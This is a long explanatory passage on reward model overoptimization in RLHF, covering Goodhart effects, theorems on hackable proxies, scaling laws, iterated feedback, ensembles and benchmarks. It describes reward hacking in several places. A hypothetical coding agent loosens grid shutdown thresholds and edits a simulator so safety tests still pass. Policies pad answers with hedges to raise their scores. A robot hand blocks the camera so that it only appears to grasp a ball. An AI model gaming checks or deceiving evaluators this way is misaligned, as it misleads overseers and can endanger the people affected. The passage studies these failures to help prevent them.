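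Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found that declines were uncommon for learned reward models on tasks with checkable answers. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following, with 32 responses to each prompt. The top-scoring responses were less likely to be correct than the average response in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in coding. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness was highest when it chose among $n = 2$ responses and had fallen by about 6 percentage points by $n = 32$. With three others, choosing by score was worse than picking a response at random for every $n$ above 1. Nemotron-340B was one of these three and by far the largest, so a reward model's size did not guarantee that it would avoid the problem.

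They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models had both the question and the answer, no curve showed a statistically reliable decline.

These results cover less optimization than the 2022 experiments. Choosing among 32 responses amounts to 2.5 nats and choosing among 256 to 4.5, while Gao and colleagues went to 10. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve past the number of responses tested, because a fault that affects only the top thousandth of scores has almost no effect until that number approaches a thousand.

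## Why does a reward model that tests as accurate fail under optimization?

A test set measures how often a reward model is right about the responses that the starting policy usually gives. Optimization shifts the policy toward the responses with the highest scores, including any that the reward model overrates. Overrated responses that were too rare to affect the test result can then make up most of the policy's output.

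*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A policy has only five possible responses to a prompt. The proxy scores A, B and C about right and overrates D and E, which the starting policy rarely gives:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward | Share at start | Share at the peak | Share after strong optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% | 0% |
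| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 30% | 13% | 0% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 16% | 55% | 20% |
| D | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 25% | 47% |
| E | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 6% | 33% |

The optimized policy is the exact solution for maximizing reward minus a KL penalty, which is the solution DPO relies on. $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the penalty's strength, so a larger $\lambda$ means more optimization. At first the policy mostly replaces A with C, which is better by both measures, and average true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67 near $\lambda = 6$. Then D and E displace C, and true reward falls to 0.40 by $\lambda = 20$. Proxy reward keeps rising throughout, from 0.30 at the start to 0.79 at the true-reward peak and 0.92 at $\lambda = 20$. With best-of-n sampling, true reward peaks at 0.68 with eight samples and then falls toward 0.10, because a large enough sample nearly always contains an E.

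If we draw pairs of different responses from the starting policy, this proxy picks the better one 94% of the time, and every mistake involves D or E. The paper also tries a proxy that overrates the common response A. Optimizing against that proxy lowers true reward from the start, but it would get only 21% of pairs right, so even a small test would expose it.

Best-of-$n$ can increase the average size of a reward model's errors by at most a factor of $n$, because the chance of returning any particular response is at most $n$ times its starting probability. If the average error on the test is 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error among the responses that best-of-4 returns is at most 0.04. For best-of-100 the limit is 1, which is the largest possible error, so the limit no longer rules anything out.

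Reinforcement learning has no such built-in cap. A response that the starting policy gives once in a million tries has a 98% chance of being absent from a test set of 10,000 pairs, yet a trained policy could give it every time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes how strong optimization pushes the policy toward outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

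Test loss may still help to rank reward models built in the same way, but it does not show how far a policy can be optimized before true reward falls. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports weak evidence for this from choosing among 1,000 responses.

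### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues used their categories to interpret the overoptimization curves.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Let the proxy $\hat X$ be the true reward $X$ plus an error $Z$ that has nothing to do with $X$. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score $\hat x$ is

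$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Suppose true reward and error both average zero and have equal variance. The fraction is then one half, so a proxy score of 4 predicts a true reward of 2, and the other 2 points are expected error. If the error has three times the variance of true reward, the fraction is one quarter, and a score of 4 predicts a true reward of only 1.

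This effect makes the gains smaller than the proxy suggests, but it never produces a decline. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always predicts a higher true reward. With equal variances, for example, a proxy score of 8 predicts a true reward of 4. Since Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, either the errors in their reward models broke the formula's assumptions or another effect lowered the reward.

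Gao and colleagues mainly suspected *extremal* Goodhart, in which a relation that held in the training data breaks down outside it. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would learn to favor length. The policy would then write answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They attributed most of the $\beta$ term, which bends the curve downward in their fitted laws, to extremal Goodhart.

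In *causal* Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like the regressional effect in their data, with the score rising while quality does not. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, which their experiments did not capture.

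### Rare but enormous errors

The regressional formula assumes normally distributed errors, which are very rarely extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined whether a KL penalty prevents overoptimization when extreme errors are more common.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. For example, a distribution is heavy-tailed if that chance is $1/t^3$ and light-tailed if it is $e^{-t}$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as you like. If true reward is light-tailed, so that the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, such a policy has almost the same average true reward as the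 starting policy.

If the policy learns to give responses with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, its average proxy reward rises by at least 10 or so. With the $1/t^3$ tail, the starting policy gave such responses once in a billion tries, and the change produces a KL divergence from that policy of about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead learns to give responses with errors above 1,000,000 in one case out of 100,000, the gain is at least as large, and the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With the $e^{-t}$ tail, both changes produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

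The theorem shows that these policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought reward and divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. They were more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Once proxy reward is large under such a cap, the policy gains more from making its exploits more extreme than from improving its other responses.

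Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. The independence assumption matters a great deal. They give an example in which true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about responses whose true reward is more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the responses in between, it adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.

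This proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward, and its errors are light-tailed. But only about one response in a billion has a true reward of 6, so a response with a proxy score of 6 is almost always a middling one with a large positive error. The average true reward of responses that reach a given proxy score stays below 1, however high that score is.

### Features missing from the proxy

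A proxy can also fail because it leaves out something people care about. The evaluator may be unable to see it, as with joint torque in the 2017 robot experiments, or it may be hard to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a system that keeps improving a proxy in a world with limited resources.

Their example is a recommender system whose designer values four things equally: advertising income, meaningful interactions, variety of content, and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy reward counts only income and interactions.

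Suppose income and interactions start at 1 each, variety and well-being start at 7 each, and no feature can fall below zero. True reward starts at 16. As the system shifts resources toward income and interactions, true reward rises to a peak of 20, when all four features equal 5. The proxy has risen from 2 to 10 by then, but it reaches its maximum of 14.1 only when income and interactions are at about 7.1 each and the other two features are at zero. True reward is then also 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

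In general, if the process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when true reward eventually drops below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or unacceptable, which tends to hold when each feature brings diminishing returns or becomes harder and harder to increase. At least one omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough to lower true reward by that much. In the example, the floor at zero limits the loss.

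The theorem holds for every optimization method that pushes the proxy to its limit, so a better algorithm would not prevent the loss. The loss disappears if the system can improve the proxy without changing the omitted features, because every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. Gao and colleagues noted that the curves in this toy model look very similar to those they measured for language models.

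### How rarely a proxy is safe for every policy

Some omissions are harmless, which raises the question of whether a simplified proxy could be safe no matter how a policy is optimized against it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

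"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not, because the proxy and the owner never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

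The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time averages a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Optimizing the proxy would therefore favor the first policy, even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. If a set of policies includes some policy and all slight variations of its action probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable on that set only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically. The theorem also covers the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, so looking only at those does not help. Only some restricted sets are exempt. For a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that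 differs from the true ranking always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified.

This result does not contradict the argument by Leike and colleagues that a suitable reward function exists. Their argument requires only the optimal policy to be aligned, whereas Skalse and colleagues compare all policies, including those that training passes through.

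Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition of "hackable" is very strict. A proxy reward counts as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only on policies that training would never encounter, or if the resulting loss is tiny. The definition also counts disagreements where a policy has a low proxy score and a high true reward, which are mostly harmless, since a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change. "Hackable" therefore means that a decline in true reward is possible, however small or unlikely. The paper still concludes that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommends using them to train policies in a controlled setting and validating those policies before deployment.

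### Correlation under the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a standard that ordinary proxies could meet, so they require only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. They call such a proxy hacked if optimizing it leaves true reward lower than under the starting policy.

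A designer who wants self-driving cars to shorten everyone's commute might reward their controller for average speed as a proxy. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes in the ordinary traffic the designer had in mind, but the controller may find a way to raise average speed without shortening commutes.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the correlation does guarantee a lower bound on the improvement in true reward as long as the policy stays close to its starting point. A stronger correlation allows more optimization. The bound measures the policy's change using the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average, under the starting policy, of the squared relative change in each probability. This divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare behavior common.

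For a policy that gives single responses, the reasoning is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy, and split the proxy into $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and changing the policy can shift its average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. Any further rise in the proxy must come from true reward:

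$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta \hat R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with true reward. Best-of-4 sampling raises the proxy by 1.03 standard deviations. The part of the proxy uncorrelated with true reward can contribute at most 0.68 standard deviations, so true reward must rise by at least 0.44 of its own standard deviations. Best-of-32 raises the proxy by 2.07, but the uncorrelated part could now contribute 2.34, enough to explain the whole increase. True reward may well keep rising, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it.

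### How much information a safe proxy would need

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much a designer would have to communicate for unlimited optimization to be safe. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, and a system capable enough to find the attainable outcome that scores highest on its proxy.

In their model, incompetent systems are harmless. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained network just falls over. The danger comes from a capable system with a slightly wrong objective. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could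 patch the reward to forbid these changes, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

A simplified case shows where the theorem comes from. Suppose that 1% of all conceivable outcomes are safe, and that only one outcome in a million will turn out to be attainable. The designer does not know which ones when specifying the proxy. We can picture the outcomes as sorted at random into a million groups, of which a single group later proves attainable. The system will pick whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. For the pick to be safe 90% of the time, the proxy must contain enough information to choose well in every group. Raising the chance of a safe pick from 1% to 90% takes at least

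$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 5.5 \text{ bits}$$

per group, or 5.5 million bits in all. The general bound has the same form: the information needed to pick a safe outcome, divided by the chance that any given outcome is attainable.

Five and a half million bits is about 0.7 megabytes, smaller than many preference datasets. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic numbers to be vastly larger. For the coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that a safe proxy is out of reach depends on these estimates, which do not come from the theorem.

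It also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize from the examples people judge to new ones. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within clusters of similar outcomes but none between clusters. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of clusters to cover would still be enormous, and they leave other kinds of generalization to later work.

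A theorem called Goldilocks' Law shows that limited optimization can still help. Under a mild condition, even a small amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on an uninformed policy, provided that a penalty keeps the system close to that policy.

### Which of these conditions hold in real reward models?

According to these results, overoptimization should be mild when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and when the policy stays near its starting point. It should be severe when the most overrated responses are also bad, or when the policy can raise its score by sacrificing something the proxy omits. Researchers have checked only some of these conditions in real reward models.

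Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

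Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method that others had developed for attacking chatbots. The best input they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise average reward by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13.4 nats. The heavy-tail theorem requires the opposite, a large gain in reward for a small divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible inputs, so it doesn't rule out a more exploitable one.

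Light-tailed errors that are independent of a response's quality should not cause true reward to decline under optimization. Gao and colleagues nevertheless measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, with the responses that a reward model greatly overrates tending to be bad, but they did not measure this dependence directly. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models have heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not. In the five-response example, the errors also depend on quality. None exceeds 0.9, but true reward falls because the two overrated responses are worse than the one they displace.

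Laidlaw and colleagues checked the correlation condition in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. In all four settings, proxy and true reward were correlated under the starting policy. When they optimized the proxy without a penalty, the correlation broke down and true reward fell below its starting level.

A typical language model can vary the probability of each word slightly, so no experiment is needed to show that it meets the condition in Skalse and colleagues' theorem. The theorem therefore applies to any reward model that does not rank policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022, however, that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted features and Marklund and colleagues' theorem on the information a safe proxy needs have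 less empirical support, since both papers illustrate their results with stylized examples. Testing the first on a real reward model would require a list of what people care about that the model leaves out, and testing the second would require an estimate of how rare safe outcomes are.

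## How much do more labels, fresh feedback and better reward models help?

More labels, fresh feedback and better reward models can all raise the true reward that a policy reaches, but none has removed overoptimization in experiments. Additional labels help less as the dataset grows. Fresh feedback on the policy's latest behavior prevents the worst declines in true reward, with most of the benefit coming in the first three rounds. Changes to the reward model have helped in some experiments but not others, and the usual benchmarks don't reliably predict which reward model will produce the best policy.

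### The return on more comparisons

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT supplied the missing formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, the furthest that the policy may move from its starting point. The largest achievable gain in true reward then grows roughly as

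$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The smaller of the two quantities limits improvement. More data does not help when the policy is barely allowed to change, and allowing larger changes does not help when there is too little data to tell which changes are improvements.

The proof uses a simple model in which the true rewards of a large pool of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the pool is suitable as answers. The gain then has two upper limits.

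The KL budget is one limit on how much a policy can raise the average reward. Moving $K$ nats away from a policy that uses no reward information can raise it by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses with a perfect scorer uses 5.9 nats and gains $3.24\sigma$, close to the limit of $3.44\sigma$.

The amount of comparison data sets the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, about $2pM$ of which suit a given prompt, and the comparisons contain no information about the rest of the pool. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every compared response could do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so the gain from any reward model fitted to the data cannot grow faster than the square root of $\log M$.

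Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get near these ceilings. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives a full ranking of them. The policy then picks the top response from a random subset small enough to fit the KL budget. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling when $M$ and $K$ are large.

The two ceilings are equal when $K$ is about $\log(pM)$, so each tenfold increase in data supports about 2.3 more nats of optimization. For best-of-n, this is equivalent to choosing among roughly ten times as many responses.

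The model assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalize. The theorem limits how high true reward can peak, but it doesn't explain why true reward then falls. The ideal reward model in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, and optimizing that score never lowers expected true reward.

### Testing the law

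Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts people sent to a public chatbot comparison site. The researchers increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by training the proxies on more of these prompts. They then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached.

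They fitted the peaks with a line of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$. With error-free labels, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation at every proxy size. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy but significantly worse for the two larger ones. The fit was equally good when they reweighted the responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. However, they did not train any policy, and best-of-n reached only about 8 nats.

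Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Gold reward may not have risen by the same percentage, because the fitted line also includes the constant $a$, but this constant cancels when we compare increases. If the law continued to hold, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add only 77% as much gold reward as the first.

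### Random errors and systematic errors

The law also held with a large amount of labeling error. In a second set of runs with the two smaller proxies, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, so the worse response was sometimes labeled as the better one. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the error-free ones. The square-root-logarithmic curve still explained about 95% of the variation.

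The proof shows why such errors do limited damage. It ranks responses by the share of their comparisons that they win. A better response is more likely to win each comparison, so with enough comparisons it wins a larger share despite individual mistakes.

Using more labels to average out mistakes depends on evaluators being right more often than wrong. If people pick the better of two responses 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of 101 people picks it 98% of the time. But if a flaw is hard to see and people pick the better response only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 98% of the time. More labels then make the reward model more likely to score the worse response higher, unless someone knows how the evaluators err and can correct for it.

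Like the 2022 experiments, this one could not include errors of that kind, so the law describes only how fast a reward model can learn the evaluator's standard. More data does not correct any difference between that standard and what people want.

### Fresh feedback

Refitting the reward model to fresh comparisons throughout training prevented lasting reward hacking in the Atari experiments. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much this approach should help. They divided a total distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, with a new reward model for each. Every round then gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

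$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The gain over a single round is $\beta d\log k$. With the invented coefficients used earlier for reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, gold reward at $d = 4$ would rise from 0.89 with one round to 2.00 with four. Under the formula, the peak is also $k$ times as high and occurs at $k$ times the value of $d$.

That cannot continue forever, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short. The formula also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Even if those assumptions hold, retraining would not reduce the errors captured by $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues attributed these errors to regressional Goodhart, the part that acts like random noise in the score.

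In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured overoptimization over four rounds of training. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a proxy reward model and ran reinforcement learning against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxies had 70 million, and the gold model that labeled the comparisons had 7 billion. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

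After one round, gold reward collapsed once divergence exceeded about 200 nats, and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with every round but never closed, and improvement slowed after the third.

Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. By the fourth round, that meant four times as much data as in the first, so part of the benefit came from quantity. But Wolf and colleagues found that using only the newest comparisons, or a mixed sample of fixed size, also prevented the collapse, which suggests that fresh data helps for reasons besides its amount.

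Restarting each round from the original policy limits how far training can go. But when each round continued from the previous round's policy, overoptimization in the early rounds did lasting damage. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

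These results do not confirm the $\log k$ formula. The formula describes a policy that keeps moving outward from where it last stopped, and that arrangement worked worst. In the arrangement that worked best, the policy started over each time, so the distances did not accumulate. The experiment's evaluator was also right by definition. Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies can adapt to each other during repeated training in a way that stabilizes their shared blind spots.

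Developers can also look for a reward model's mistakes before a policy exploits them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used one policy trained to give good responses and another trained on reversed preferences to give bad ones. At each word, they steered the good policy toward likely continuations that the reward model scored low, and the bad policy toward those it scored high. They generated variants of 5% of the training examples this way, added the ones that the reward model misjudged to the training data with the correct preferences, and retrained the model.

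The retrained model was generally more robust when the researchers padded responses, repeated phrases, or misspelled or capitalized harmful words, and it remained about as accurate on ordinary test pairs. The corrections assumed that the good policy produced good responses and the bad policy produced bad ones, an assumption the researchers checked with two other language models. They do not present the method as a universal solution to reward hacking.

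### Ensembles and pessimistic training

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that score the same response. Models trained on different samples of the data or started from different random parameters may make different mistakes, so disagreement between them is a sign that the score is unreliable.

When several reward models score each response, the way their scores are combined can change which response ranks highest. Suppose three models give one response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and a second response 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.57, despite its one low score. Ranking by the lowest score instead favors the second. This rule is *pessimistic* because it uses the worst score when the models disagree. Neither rule helps if all three models overrate the same response, which is likely when they were trained on the same biased labels.

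*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) proposed combining ensembles with this kind of pessimism. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded more cautiously, in their paper's title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds in two ways, by averaging their scores and by taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, both methods did much better, and by the fourth round they came close to the result of pooling all the data. The value of an ensemble may therefore depend on how good its members are.

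Pessimism also has theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires the comparisons to cover the relevant responses well enough.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that cautious training can make later overoptimization worse. They used DPO to train three copies of a 14-billion-parameter policy, with a weak, a medium and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They then trained each copy further against the average score of three small reward models (the proxy reward) and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. To measure overoptimization, they divided proxy reward and accuracy by their starting values and added up the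 gap whenever the proxy was ahead. The totals were 31, 43 and 146, with the largest for the policy trained with the strong penalty.

The evidence for this paradox is weak. It consists of three numbers in increasing order, which would happen by chance one time in six. The setting that made the first stage more cautious also strengthened the penalty in the second, so the experiment doesn't show which stage mattered. The damage measure is also doubtful. In the run with the weak penalty, the gap fell as low as minus three million, which suggests division by a starting accuracy close to zero. The measure also leaves out negative gaps, which mean that accuracy grew more than the proxy, each relative to its starting value.

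Sahoo and colleagues explain the effect by saying that a stronger penalty makes the policy's responses less varied, and so makes the policy more prone to exploit the reward models. But their three policies were almost equally varied before the second stage, and in their appendix they derive the opposite relation, in which variety increases with the penalty. It is still unclear whether cautious early training can worsen later exploitation.

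### Scores that distinguish equally good responses

Even a reward model that ranks every good response above every bad one can mislead a policy by giving different scores to equally good responses. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this *oversensitivity* in *Discretizing Reward Models*. When scoring answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, the popular reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, although both answers are correct. A policy trained on such scores can keep earning more reward by changing features that don't affect quality.

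Their remedy is to replace the exact scores with a few grades. They run the reward model four times on each response, switching off a random 2% of its internal units each time, to see how much the score varies. They then group responses whose scores are probably within a chosen distance of each other and use the group's rank as the reward.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method under optimization by building a reward model with a known flaw. In 80% of its training pairs, the better response followed instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used more hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the exact scores first became better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A policy trained on grades hedged a little more but did not become less correct. Clipping the most extreme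 scores worked well when only 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging, but failed badly at 20%.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with four existing reward models, three sets of test questions and two penalty strengths. Grades were clearly better than exact scores in 10 of the 24 comparisons and not significantly worse in any. Much of the benefit came from avoiding the harm done by training on exact scores. With a reward model called ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, training on exact scores lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 47% to 21%, while training on grades left it at 45%. But with another reward model, one of the three runs with grades collapsed, which lowered the average accuracy with grades to 33%, compared with 52% for exact scores.

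In the same paper, averaging the four scores from the randomly altered copies, a low-compute form of ensemble, did not improve on the original score for any of the four reward models. These copies share nearly all their parameters, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained models.

Grades can remove only errors that are small compared with the difference between good and bad responses. The paper's theory assumes that errors are at most half that difference. A bad response that the reward model greatly overrates still ends up in the top group, and such responses caused true reward to fall in the earlier examples.

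### Do benchmarks predict the quality of the trained policy?

Developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark, a fixed collection of responses that people or programs have already judged. A model's score is how often it prefers the right response. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, the best models reach 94% on the widely used RewardBench and 84% on its successor.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between reward models' scores on existing benchmarks and the performance of policies optimized against them. In experiments with artificial labels, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

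*RewardBench 2* (2025) suggests that, among good reward models, benchmark scores predict little about the quality of the resulting policies. Eight reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them with reinforcement learning all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on other tests. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy, and the correlation between benchmark scores and policy averages was slightly negative, at −0.22. All eight belonged to the paper's group of strong models, so the benchmark may still separate good reward models from poor ones.

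*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), however, found that a reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted human votes on the policies trained against it better than the other measures tested. A reward model's lowest score across different kinds of task may predict those votes better than its average score. The paper's explanation is that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area during training.

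The choice of test examples also matters. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduces RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one correct solution with many incorrect ones. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly.

Kim and colleagues draw three lessons for designing benchmarks. The good and bad responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness, because otherwise a reward model can pass by scoring responses on length or style. The test should compare many good responses with many bad ones, and the responses should come from a variety of models.

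They also advise against choosing a benchmark only because it predicts overoptimization, since benchmarks that predicted it extremely well were worse at predicting performance on some tasks. For example, a policy can't overoptimize a reward model that gives every response the same score, but it can't learn anything from that model either.

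## What does a policy learn when the evaluator sees only part of what it did?

A policy learns to do whatever looks best to the evaluator, even if something else would be better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping the ball.

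The reward model had correctly learned that people preferred those clips. Google DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to the human feedback. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

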